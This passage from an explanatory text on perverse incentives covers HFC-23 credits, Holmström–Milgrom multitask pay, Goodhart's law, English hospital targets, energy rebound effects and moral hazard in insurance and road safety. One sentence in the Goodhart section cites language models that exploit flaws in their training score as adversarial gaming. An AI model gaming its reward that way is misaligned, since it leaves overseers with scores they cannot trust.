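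Whether the credits increased total emissions depends on how they compare with what the factories would have released without them. Suppose a factory would have released 100 tonnes of HFC-23. With credits on offer, it makes 130 tonnes and burns them all. Its own emissions fall by 100 tonnes, but it sells credits for 130, and the buyers emit the equivalent of 130 tonnes elsewhere. Total emissions rise by the equivalent of 30 tonnes. Now suppose the factory would have grown and released 130 tonnes without credits. If it burns all 130 but its cap allows credits for only 100, total emissions fall by the equivalent of 30 tonnes.

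Munnings and colleagues compared these two errors at 12 plants in China and Mexico and concluded that they probably almost cancelled out. The caps were fixed while refrigerant production was growing fast, so plants destroyed a lot of gas without earning credits for it. The average waste rate at these plants fell slightly, from 3.2 per cent in 2002, before the owners knew about the credits, to 2.83 per cent in 2012, though it might have fallen further without the credits. The conclusion also depends on how much HFC-23 the plants would otherwise have released, and the forecasts the researchers used for developing countries ranged from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes over 12 years. There is strong evidence that factories responded to the perverse incentive, but not that the whole scheme backfired.

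The regulators later cut the maximum creditable waste rate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The lowest rate on record at any plant was 1.37 per cent, so making extra waste no longer earned extra credits. New Zealand banned its companies from using HFC-23 credits in December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. Withdrawing the reward created a problem like that of the caged snakes, because the plants would release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme and switched off their incinerators.

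### Workers with several tasks

A reward can do harm even when nobody cheats. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a school can measure how well a teacher prepares pupils for a test, but not how well she encourages their curiosity. Both take time and energy, so a bonus for test results leads her to put less effort into encouraging curiosity.

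In a simple version with two tasks, where luck plays no part in the results, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is

bonus = V₁ − d × V₂

Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 30 to the school (V₁) and an extra hour spent on curiosity is worth 40 (V₂). Let d be the hours of curiosity the teacher gives up for each extra hour of test preparation. If d is 0.5, the best bonus is 10. If d is 0.75, the best bonus is zero, and the school should pay a plain salary. If d is 1, any bonus does more harm than good, although test results will improve.

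The best bonus is even smaller when results depend partly on luck, such as which pupils are ill on the day of the test. A bonus tied to those results makes the teacher's pay uncertain, so the school has to pay her more overall for her to accept the risk.

Holmström and Milgrom assumed that the worker would put some effort into the unmeasured task without a bonus, perhaps because she enjoys it. They did not consider that a payment or a fine might weaken that motive. One of their remedies was to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and can earn a bonus, while another does the rest on a salary.

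### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor.

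David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018. A school that judges its teachers by test scores could encounter all four.

| Variant | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is partly luck, so the top scorers are partly the luckiest | Teachers promoted for one year's results do less well the next year |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the outcome only within the usual range | A few practice tests help pupils, but daily ones leave no time for reading |
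| Causal | The measure and the outcome go together without the first causing the second | Good readers own many books, but giving books to every pupil does not make them all good readers |
| Adversarial | People with other goals manipulate the measure | Teachers correct the answer sheets before handing them in |

The cobra effect is an example of the adversarial variant, as are language models that exploit flaws in the score they are trained on. The other variants can occur even when everyone is honest, so auditing the teachers would not prevent them. They also differ in severity. Promoting lucky teachers usually just brings less improvement than the school hoped for, but too many practice tests could leave pupils reading worse than before.

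### Hospital targets in England

Between 2001 and 2005, the British government gave every English hospital and ambulance service an annual rating of zero to three stars, based largely on whether it met targets such as maximum waiting times. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated services could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in 2006.

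The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. But Bevan and Hood found extensive gaming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of admission. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of them had altered their recorded times to meet the target.

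One case closely matches Holmström and Milgrom's model. An eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In these cases, some of the improvement was false or left other patients worse off, but later research found that much of it was real. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not enforce its targets in the same way. They found that the English regime shortened waits for planned treatment, and they saw no sign that hospitals neglected the other kinds of care they examined. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated what waits would have been without the four-hour target and compared them with actual waits. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes on average and reduced their mortality by 14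 per cent, although it also led doctors to admit more people to hospital. A forecaster who knew only Goodhart's law might have predicted that ambulance times would be altered, but not that the four-hour target would save lives.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to pay for the outcome itself. Hanoi could have set traps in the same streets every month and rewarded district officials when the traps caught fewer rats. But the number of rats also depends on the weather and on arriving ships, so the officials' pay would have depended partly on luck.

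Another option is to make faking harder. Paying only for whole rats would have stopped people from cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, but not from farming them. It would also have left officials with thousands of corpses, which is why they had asked for tails. Bevan and Hood recommended more auditing and less predictable measurement. Some English hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations when they knew inspectors would be measuring emergency waits. Surprise checks would prevent that, but managers may find it unfair not to know what they will be judged on.

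A council can also keep the reward below the cost of faking, as with the bounty of just under 6 coins. But it needs to know that cost, and a single breeder who can raise snakes for 3 coins each would defeat the plan. A low reward also limits what honest people will do, since no one in the snake town would hunt the snakes that cost 8 coins each to catch.

Adding more measures helps if they cover work that people would otherwise neglect. A target for follow-up appointments might have protected the eye patients. But every new target takes effort to monitor and may draw attention away from something that nobody measures.

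If breeding has already begun, the council should deal with the caged snakes before it cancels the bounty. It could buy them for 1 coin each. The owners would accept because the snakes will soon be worthless, and nobody would breed more at that price. This works only if the council can find the cages or persuade the owners to come forward.

For HFC-23, critics proposed paying factories directly for the cost of incineration, which would have removed the profit from making extra waste. Governments later chose regulation instead, agreeing in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol that factories would have to destroy the gas as far as practicable. A legal duty removes the reward for making waste, but someone still has to check that the incinerators are running. In 2020, Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated from air samples that global HFC-23 emissions had reached a record high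 in 2018, although reported cuts in China and India implied a steep fall.

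## Rebound effects

Hanoi's rat farmers were responding to a payment. People can also cancel part of a policy's benefit when nobody pays them to, because the policy has made something cheaper. Governments promote efficient cars, heating systems and refrigerators to save energy. But an efficient car costs less to drive, so its owner may drive further and burn some of the fuel she would have saved. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect and measure it as

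rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

This is the offset share applied to efficiency. The expected saving assumes that people use the service exactly as much as before.

Suppose a woman drives 10,000 km a year and replaces a car that burns 8 litres per 100 km with one that burns 6. The old car used 800 litres a year. If she still drives 10,000 km, the new one will use 600, so the expected saving is 200 litres.

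| Distance in the new car (km) | Fuel used (litres) | Actual saving (litres) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 200 | 0% |
| 11,000 | 660 | 140 | 30% |
| 13,333 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 15,000 | 900 | −100 | 150% |

If a driver who used to cover 10,000 km gets a car that uses a quarter less fuel per kilometre, backfire begins above about 13,333 km. She is then driving over a third further and using more fuel than before. The threshold depends on how much efficiency improves. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (Britto, Oliveira and Kleinebrahm, 2026) gives the example of a home whose heating efficiency rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The household would have to use over 40 per cent more heat before its fuel use exceeded the old level.

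### From price elasticity to rebound

Most researchers estimate rebound indirectly, from how people respond to prices. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1 per cent. It is usually negative, because people buy less of something when it gets more expensive.

For a driver, the relevant price is the cost of fuel per kilometre. If her car becomes 1 per cent more efficient, that cost falls by about 1 per cent. With an elasticity of E, the distance she drives rises by −E per cent. Her fuel use would have fallen by 1 per cent if she had driven no further, but now falls by only 1 + E per cent. Therefore

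direct rebound = 1 − (1 + E) ÷ 1 = −E

An elasticity of −0.5 means a rebound of 50 per cent, and backfire requires an elasticity below −1. For large improvements, elasticity and rebound match only approximately. The driver who drives 11,000 km instead of 10,000 has an elasticity of about −0.33 and a rebound of 30 per cent.

The derivation assumes that people react to an efficient car just as they would to cheap fuel. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) describes mixed evidence on this. One study found a weaker response to efficiency than to fuel prices, perhaps because people notice the price whenever they pay a bill. Another found no difference, and a third found a stronger response to efficiency, perhaps because people expect it to last.

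The derivation also assumes that the efficiency gain is free and leaves the product otherwise unchanged, which Gillingham and colleagues call a "zero-cost breakthrough". A law that requires efficient cars may also make them smaller or more expensive, and either change could affect how many people buy them and how far they drive. Finally, the elasticity must be for a single service. A household's response to the price of electricity combines changes in its use of lights, heaters and everything else, so it does not show what would happen if only the air conditioner became more efficient.

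### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The driver's extra 1,000 km are direct rebound, because she uses more of the service that became cheaper. She also has the money she would have spent on the 140 litres she no longer buys. If she spends it on a flight and her share of the fuel is equivalent to 60 litres, this indirect rebound reduces the net saving to 80 litres and raises the total rebound from 30 to 60 per cent. If she spends it on books, the indirect rebound will be much smaller.

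Economy-wide rebound also includes how everyone else responds. When many drivers save fuel, its price may fall, which encourages other people to buy it. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) gives the example of efficient engines that make cars more attractive, so that manufacturers need more steel, rubber, plastic and copper, all of which take energy to produce.

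Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Some count economy-wide responses as part of indirect rebound, so two estimates of "indirect rebound" may measure different things.

### Jevons's coal and the Khazzoom-Brookes argument

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount Britain burned. Better steam engines made steam power cheap enough for new uses, and he believed these engines had contributed to a tenfold rise in British coal consumption between 1830 and 1863. The claim that efficiency raises energy use became known as the Jevons paradox.

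The tenfold rise in coal use does not prove that more efficient engines increased consumption, because Britain was industrializing and its population was growing. It would probably have burned much more coal in 1863 than in 1830 even with the old engines.

The idea returned after the oil crises of the 1970s. In 1980 the economist Daniel Khazzoom argued that efficiency standards for cars and household appliances would save less than engineers expected, because people would use the products more. The British economist Len Brookes made the argument for whole economies. He argued that efficient use of energy raises productivity, and that a more productive economy grows and uses more energy. Harry Saunders later built simple models of economic growth in which this growth could cause backfire.

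Advocates of efficiency rejected Brookes's claims, and the debate became "really polarized", as the researcher Steven Sorrell recalled in the Breakthrough Institute interview *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*. Sorrell reviewed the case for the paradox in 2009 and, according to the economist Stern (2020), found that it rested largely on rhetoric, anecdotes and restrictive models, and that nobody could yet say whether backfire was common. But he concluded that economy-wide rebound was probably larger than most analysts assumed.

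### Refrigerators and air conditioners in Mexico

Direct rebound is easier to study because researchers can compare a household's energy bills before and after it buys an efficient appliance. Between 2009 and 2012, a Mexican programme helped 1.9 million households replace refrigerators and air conditioners that were at least ten years old. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) evaluated the programme in *Cash for Coolers*, using the billing records of more than 25 million customers.

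Their working paper, *The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency* (2012), covers 957,080 participating households. The economists compared the change in each household's electricity use after the replacement with the change among non-participants over the same months. In one version, they matched each participant with a nearby neighbour who had previously used a similar amount of electricity. The results differed greatly from the World Bank's predictions.

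| Appliance | Predicted saving (kWh a year) | Actual saving (kWh a year) | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 481 | 134 | 72% |
| Air conditioner | 1,200 | −92 | 108% |

The programme backfired for air conditioners but still saved about 100 gigawatt hours a year overall, because roughly nine in ten of the appliances were refrigerators.

Rebound can explain little of the shortfall for refrigerators. Most people leave a refrigerator plugged in all day whatever it costs to run, so they can hardly use it more. Davis and colleagues suggested other causes. New models were often larger and had extra features, such as an ice dispenser in the door, which adds about 80 kWh a year. Some of the old refrigerators probably worked badly or not at all. The programme also reserved its most generous subsidies for households that used little electricity, which excluded many of those with very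 inefficient appliances.

Rebound is a better explanation for the air conditioners. Households can easily run an air conditioner for longer, and those that used to rely on a fan or open windows on all but the hottest days have a reason to do so once cooling is cheaper. Electricity use barely changed in winter but rose by about 15 kWh a month in summer. However, the 108 per cent cannot all be attributed to rebound, because the new air conditioners were also quieter and easier to control, and a family whose old one had broken would use more electricity with any working replacement.

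Other household services resemble refrigeration. An earlier draft of *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2012) cited a field trial in which the cost of running a washing machine had almost no effect on how much laundry people did. Laundry also takes time, which a cheaper wash does not save. A forecaster who expected a large rebound from every efficient appliance would therefore often be wrong.

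### Estimates for whole economies

Estimates of economy-wide rebound are much higher. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies. Most put the rebound at 50 per cent or more, but the methods varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results statistically.

Of the 33 studies, 21 used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how all the markets in an economy adjust to a change. Researchers run such a model with and without an efficiency gain and compare energy use. The answer depends heavily on the elasticities they assume. Most of the other studies estimated rebound from historical data. Santetti surveyed results of both kinds, including these:

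| Economy | Method | Estimated rebound |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Simulation | 30% at first, 50% in the long run |
| Spain | Simulation | 87% in the long run |
| Austria (households) | Simulation | 65% |
| United States, 1980–2010 | Historical data on output, capital, labour and energy | 13% |
| United States, 1995–2009 | Historical data on output, as part of a 40-country study | 104% |
| United States, 1973–2016 | Historical data on energy use, prices and GDP | 100% after four years |

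In the Austrian model, direct rebound was 8 to 12 per cent, and indirect effects made up the rest. Small estimates from household studies and large economy-wide estimates can therefore both be right. The three American figures are harder to reconcile because they cover overlapping years in one country and range from a modest loss of savings to slight backfire.

Santetti also made a new estimate for the United States, using a statistical model of energy use, energy prices and economic activity in which the relationships between them can change over time. He treated an unexpected fall in energy use as an efficiency gain if prices and economic activity did not explain it, and then tracked energy use after the fall. Nearly all of the saving disappeared within about three years.

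This method is weak because energy use can also fall unexpectedly for other reasons. If it fell because of a mild winter, for example, it would later return to normal without any rebound, but the model could record a loss of 100 per cent. Statistical controls make this error less likely but cannot rule it out.

Gillingham and colleagues concluded that existing research offered little support for backfire, though they thought economists understood the economy-wide effects poorly. Brockway and colleagues were more worried, finding that the models behind global energy scenarios leave out many causes of rebound and may therefore underestimate how fast energy demand will grow. Both positions fit a typical rebound of, say, 60 per cent, which would leave efficiency policies useful but far less effective than planned.

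### New roads and new traffic

Widening a road makes trips faster, and people respond by driving more, much as they do when driving takes less fuel. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) compared the length of interstate highway lanes with the distance people drove on them in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003.

A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or in declining cities that need help. The two economists therefore used differences in road supply that trace back to the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. These routes help to predict where highways run now, but the people who chose them could not have been responding to traffic in 1983 or later. This argument works only if the old routes have no other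 connection with modern traffic, so the economists also accounted for population and geography.

Their preferred estimate was an elasticity of 1.03, meaning that 10 per cent more lanes brought about 10.3 per cent more traffic. If traffic had stayed the same, the new lanes would have reduced the number of vehicles per lane by about 9 per cent, but that number hardly changed. The offset share is therefore close to 1, and the benefit for congestion was almost entirely lost. The margin of error for the elasticity runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.25, so new lanes may have eased congestion a little or made it slightly worse.

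Residents drove more, businesses sent more trucks, and people moved to cities with plenty of roads. Little of the added traffic came from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that running more buses reduced traffic, which fits the same explanation, because other drivers take the place of those who switch to the bus.

### A green leaf on a taxi app

People may also use a service more because it makes them feel less guilty. Psychologists call this moral licensing. Someone who has done a good deed feels entitled to do something less good. Zeqiri, Rietzler and Rukzio (2026) looked for this response in an online experiment with 75 Americans, reported in *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing*.

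Participants imagined meeting a friend and chose between walking and ordering a car through an app for ten trips of half a mile to two miles. They did this in five rounds. In one, the app offered only petrol cars. In the other four, it also offered an electric car marked with a green leaf, either alone or with further information, such as the carbon dioxide saved.

When the electric car was labelled with only a leaf, the odds that someone would ride instead of walk were 1.94 times as high as with petrol cars alone. Participants also felt that riding used up less "moral credit". The electric car cost a dollar more, so a lower price cannot explain the result. The effect was modest, with the average number of rides rising from 6.5 to 6.9 out of ten. Averaged over all distances, the three more informative labels had no statistically reliable effect, although two of them increased riding on longer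 trips.

The extra rides would probably not have cancelled the environmental benefit. With the leaf, 62 per cent of rides were in the electric car. If an electric ride produces half the emissions of a petrol ride and all trips are equally long, the rebound comes to about 12 per cent. Zeqiri and colleagues did not measure emissions or test whether moral credit caused the choices, and they stressed that they had not measured rebound in the strict sense. In their written comments, participants mostly said they wanted to save time and effort, though one added that with the eco version "I don't feel quite as guilty".

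### Rebound over time

Rebound can change from year to year, which a single percentage does not show. Britto and colleagues modelled a household that borrows money to insulate its home or improve its heating. They compared its energy use at every moment after the work with what it would have used without the investment. Rebound occurs when the household uses more heat than it would have otherwise, and backfire occurs when it uses more fuel.

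On this definition, a household can save fuel for some years and backfire later. At first, loan payments may leave it with little to spend on extra warmth. If it gets richer, it spends more on everything, including heat, which makes both rebound and backfire more likely.

### When rebound is worth having

Rebound reduces energy savings because people get more of something they want, such as a cool bedroom or a visit to friends. Whether society gains depends on how much the extra use harms others.

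Suppose fuel costs €1.50 a litre. The driver's old car cost her 12 cents per kilometre in fuel, and the new one costs 9. She drives 1,000 extra kilometres at 9 cents that she didn't drive at 12, so each must be worth between 9 and 12 cents to her. If their values are spread evenly across that range, she gains 1.5 cents per kilometre on average, or €15 a year. The extra driving burns 60 litres, so it does more harm than good only if each litre costs other people more than 25 cents, in pollution and congestion, beyond what she already pays in fuel tax.

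Even then, the new car could be an improvement overall. She saves €300 on the 10,000 km she would have driven anyway, and she burns 140 litres less in total. Britto and colleagues argue that governments should therefore try to prevent backfire instead of suppressing rebound altogether. In their model, the investment never leaves the household worse off, and without backfire, the harm from the household's energy use does not rise either.

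A subsidy has to meet a harder test, because taxpayers pay for it. The Mexican programme cost more than $500 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevented, while Davis and colleagues valued the harm from a ton at about $20. They saw the extra cooling as a benefit to the families, but said that governments wanting to save energy should subsidize appliances that people cannot easily use more.

Governments can also tax fuel. If the price rises from €1.50 to €2 a litre, driving costs 12 cents per kilometre again, even in the efficient car, and the driver no longer has a reason to go further than before. She saves the full 200 litres but gives up the extra trips. In the Austrian model that Santetti describes, cancelling the whole rebound required a 43 per cent tax on fossil fuels.

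## Moral hazard and risk compensation

Moral hazard means that people take less care, or use more of something, when they do not bear the full cost of their conduct and nobody can fully observe it. Both conditions matter because a person who bears the whole cost has good reason to be careful, and an insurer that could see how careful its customers were could charge the careless ones more. Moral hazard differs from the effect of a more efficient car, which lowers the fuel cost of each kilometre but leaves the driver paying all of it. With moral hazard, the cost stays the same but someone else pays part of it.

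### A precaution that stops paying

Suppose the owner of a carpentry workshop has a 10 per cent chance each year of a fire that would cost 10,000. Clearing away the sawdust every evening would cost 300 a year in wages and cut the chance to 5 per cent. Without insurance, clearing it cuts her expected fire losses from 1,000 to 500 a year, so she pays the 300.

Then she buys insurance that covers 80 per cent of any loss. A fire would now cost her 2,000, so clearing the sawdust saves her only 100 a year on average. She stops clearing it, and the risk of fire doubles.

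This leaves her worse off too. An insurer that breaks even has to charge a premium equal to what it expects to pay out.

| Yearly cost to the owner | Sawdust cleared | Sawdust left |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 400 | 800 |
| Her share of the expected loss | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 1,000 |

She would save 200 a year if she could prove to the insurer that she clears the sawdust. Because she can't, the insurer charges 800 whatever she does, and clearing it would cost her 300 and save her 100. A sprinkler system would not cause this problem, because an inspector can see it and the insurer can make it a condition of cover.

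Arnott and Stiglitz (1989), in *Welfare Economics*, point out that people have no incentive to avoid an accident if they are fully insured and the insurer cannot observe their precautions, so insurers usually make them bear part of the loss. The workshop owner would clear the sawdust again if her cover fell below 40 per cent. But she would then have to pay more than 6,000 herself after a fire, which is the kind of loss she wanted insurance against.

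### Use after the loss

The sawdust example concerns care taken before a loss. Insurance can also change what people do afterwards, as when a patient with a bad back books more physiotherapy because her insurer is paying. Einav and Finkelstein (2017) report in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* that research on health insurance has mostly studied this later response. They suggest that people may not neglect their health much when they get insurance, because medical bills are probably not the worst part of being ill. But one of the few studies to test this found some evidence that people in Mexico had fewer flu shots and mammograms after a randomized campaign encouraged them to join a public insurance scheme.

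The "hidden conduct" condition fits medical care only loosely. The insurer sees every bill, but it cannot see how ill the patient is, so it cannot tell whether she would have wanted the treatment at full price.

In *Uncertainty and Medical Care*, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that the case for insurance was "overwhelming" and that governments should provide it where markets did not. He saw moral hazard as a practical limit on insurance. Doctors restrain it by certifying that a treatment is necessary, but they do so imperfectly, because they may prescribe more for convenience or to please their patients.

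Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete insurance might not be desirable even for people who dislike risk. Suppose a physiotherapy session costs 100 and is worth 60 to a patient. She would not buy it at full price, but with 80 per cent cover she pays 20 and goes. If every policyholder does the same once a year, premiums rise by 80, and each pays 100 in total for something worth 60. No patient can avoid this extra cost by staying at home, because her own visit hardly affects the premium. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* quotes Pauly as calling the extra demand "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior".

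Arrow agreed that complete insurance is no longer the best arrangement when cover changes demand. But he used the example of Judas, who profited from his betrayal, to argue that behaviour can be rational and still deserve blame.

### When a team shares the gain

Pauly's patients share the cost of their visits with everyone else, while colleagues who split profits have the opposite problem of sharing the benefit of their individual effort.

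Suppose five workers divide their firm's profit equally. An hour of extra effort by any of them adds 100 to the profit, and the worker would need at least 40 to make up for the trouble. Her share of the gain is 20, so she doesn't make the effort. If all five did, each would receive 100 and be 60 better off. With only two workers, each would get 50 from her own effort, so both would make it.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that if only a team's total output is visible, no way of dividing all of it among the members can make everyone put in the most worthwhile amount of effort. The idea behind the proof in Border (2004), *Moral hazard in teams*, is that nobody knows who slacked when output falls, so the only way to deter everyone is to cut everyone's pay. If the output of a team of five falls by 100, making each member bear the full loss would require cutting pay by 500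 in total. But the members by assumption receive all the output, so their total pay can fall by only 100.

The solution is to let an owner outside the team keep whatever the workers are not paid. If full effort produces 500, the owner could pay each worker 90 when output reaches 500 and nothing when it falls short. A worker who slacks then avoids effort worth 40 to her but loses 90. But a worker who expects the others to slack has no reason to make an effort, since the team will miss the target anyway. The owner, who normally keeps 50, would also keep 400 if a single worker failed, so she might be tempted to make one fail.

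### Moral hazard or adverse selection

If insured workshops burn down twice as often as uninsured ones, insurance may have made their owners careless, or the owners of dangerous workshops may have been more eager to buy it. The second explanation is adverse selection, in which people who expect larger losses buy more insurance. Arrow described how it can undermine a health plan that charges everyone the same premium. Rivals offer healthy people a lower price, leaving the plan with the customers who cost the most.

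The two problems produce the same pattern in the claims but need different remedies. Making owners pay a larger share of each loss would persuade a careless owner to clear her sawdust, but it would not repair anyone's old wiring. To tell the two problems apart, researchers need to study people who did not choose their own level of cover. Two American health insurance experiments studied such people.

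### The RAND and Oregon experiments

In the 1970s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned about 2,000 families to insurance plans for three to five years. Under one plan, care was free. Under others, families paid 25, 50 or 95 per cent of their medical bills up to a maximum, after which the plan paid everything. The more families had to pay, the less care they used. Willard Manning and colleagues estimated in 1987 that a plan covering only very large bills would reduce spending by 31 per cent compared with free care.

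They also estimated a price elasticity of about −0.2. Governments and researchers still use this figure in forecasts, but it is hard to apply because a patient who pays 25 per cent of each bill until she reaches her maximum, and nothing after that, does not face a single price. Einav and Finkelstein describe forecasting the effect of changing one of the RAND plans with a 25 per cent share to a constant 28 per cent. Three reasonable ways of reducing the original plan to one price gave predictions that differed by a factor of two.

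The Oregon experiment compared insurance with no insurance. In 2008 the state had limited places in a free Medicaid programme for adults on low incomes, so it held a lottery. About 75,000 people signed up, and the state drew about 30,000 names. Many winners did not apply or were not eligible, and about 10,000 enrolled.

Winning therefore raised the chance of having insurance by only about 25 percentage points. J-PAL's *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment in the United States* explains that researchers multiplied the difference between winners and losers by four to find the effect of insurance itself. This is sound as long as winning affected people's use of care only by getting them insured.

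Annual health spending rose by about $775, or 25 per cent. NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* gives these results for the first two years or so:

| Outcome | Without Medicaid | Effect of Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a doctor's office in a year | 5.5 | +2.7 |
| Emergency department visits in about 18 months | 1.02 | +0.41 |
| Share of people with depression | 30% | −9.2 points |
| Blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar | – | No detectable change |

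The rise in emergency visits surprised many people. Politicians had argued that insuring people would reduce these visits, because the uninsured crowd into emergency departments when they have no regular doctor. The policy team of Michigan's governor used this argument for expanding Medicaid there. The argument is plausible, but it overlooks that Medicaid made the emergency department free as well as the doctor's office, and the researchers found no sign that patients replaced one with the other. The outcome was perverse for anyone who wanted Medicaid to reduce emergency visits, but the program did protect poor people from medical bills and almost eliminated catastrophic medical expenses.

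### Care that people could not afford

Pauly's argument treats the extra care as wasteful because patients would not have bought it at full price, but some of them may have needed it and lacked the money. Acquatella and Marone (2025), in *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard*, give the example of someone who earns $100,000 and has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting cancer. Immunotherapy would cost $500,000, so without insurance she would settle for chemotherapy at $50,000. While healthy, she would willingly pay $1,000 for a policy that gave her a million dollars in cash if she got cancer, and she would spend half of it on immunotherapy. Insurance that covers immunotherapy raises her medical spending by $450,000, none of which is waste by her own standards.

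They then simulated a population of insured people, using earlier estimates of how much people value health care and dislike risk. With full insurance, people's freedom to use more care gave them extra protection from risk, which made up about 10 per cent of insurance's total value. The cost of overuse was only about 5 per cent. Preventing people from changing their behaviour would therefore have made them worse off on average. Unlike the argument about affordability, these percentages depend on the model's assumptions about preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

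The experiments cannot show how much of the extra care was worthwhile. In Oregon, patients made more emergency visits for problems that a family doctor could have treated, but they also had many more mammograms. Higher charges do not remove only the wasteful care. In a study cited by Einav and Finkelstein, employees whose insurance began to require a large payment before cover started cut valuable and less valuable care by similar amounts.

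### Peltzman's claim about safer cars

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour by people who feel better protected. Writers often call it moral hazard. R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work*, for example, uses that term for drivers of all-wheel-drive cars who take more risks in bad weather. But a driver who skids off a snowy road is injured herself, so she has not shifted that harm to anyone else, and her response does not depend on anyone watching her. Her risk compensation is closer to rebound, because better protection makes speed less dangerous for her. The case is different for pedestrians, because her speed endangers them too and her car does not protect them.

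In the late 1960s, American regulators began to require seat belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths. He estimated how the death rate had varied with factors such as income, speed and alcohol use before the rules, and used this to project the rate for later years. The actual rate was about as high as he projected. His figures over time also suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were, as one would expect if protected drivers had become more reckless.

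The conclusion is only as reliable as the projection. A factor missing from the projection may have raised the figures and hidden a real benefit, as the hot August did in the sprinkler town.

### How much compensation a reversal needs

Even without better data, arithmetic shows how strong a claim Peltzman was making. Suppose a safety device cuts the chance of dying in a crash by a share p. To cancel the benefit, crashes would have to increase by

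p ÷ (1 − p)

If a device halves the risk of harm in a crash, drivers would need to have twice as many crashes to cancel the benefit. If it cuts the risk by 10 per cent, about 11 per cent more crashes would be enough. If people trust a device that does nothing, any extra risk they take makes it backfire.

Deaths outside the car lower the threshold. Suppose 100 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year in a region, and seat belts cut the occupants' risk of dying in a crash by 40 per cent. The planned benefit is 40 lives a year.

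| Increase in crashes | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Lives saved | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 66 | 22 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 90 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 96 | 32 | −8 | 1.2 |

For pedestrians, the belts do harm as soon as crashes increase at all. Total deaths rise only if crashes increase by more than half.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued for a theory of risk homeostasis, in which each driver accepts a certain level of risk and adjusts her driving to return to it. If he was right, the offset share, meaning the fraction of a safety gain that riskier behavior cancels, would always be close to 1.

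Drivers probably offset only part of a seat belt's benefit, because death and injury are only part of what deters them from speeding. Suppose the drawbacks of driving fast for an hour add up to 10 for a driver, of which 4 is the risk of injury or death and 6 is fuel, fines and the risk of wrecking the car. A belt that halves the danger to her reduces the total to 8. She may drive a little faster as a result, but to cancel the belt's benefit, she would have to double her crashes in response to a one-fifth drop in the drawbacks of speeding. She might also forget that she is wearing the belt and not speed up at all.

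### Seat belts and helmets

State seat belt laws gave researchers a better test than Peltzman had, because states passed them at different times. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on belt use in each state to estimate its effect on deaths. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall. They also looked for signs of careless driving, such as more deaths among people outside the car, and found no significant evidence of it. Belts saved fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had assumed. Risk compensation could explain that shortfall, but with so little sign of careless driving, the agency's estimate may have been too high.

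The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar, although one experiment had the opposite result. In 2016 Tim Gamble and Ian Walker asked 80 adults to inflate a balloon on a computer screen. Each pump earned more money but could burst the balloon and lose it all. Half wore a bicycle helmet and half wore a baseball cap, and they believed the headgear was there to hold an eye-tracking device. Those in helmets took more risks. The result is striking because a helmet offers no protection against losing money, but a computer task is very different from cycling on a road. A 2019 review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues covered 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

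### The dispute over naloxone

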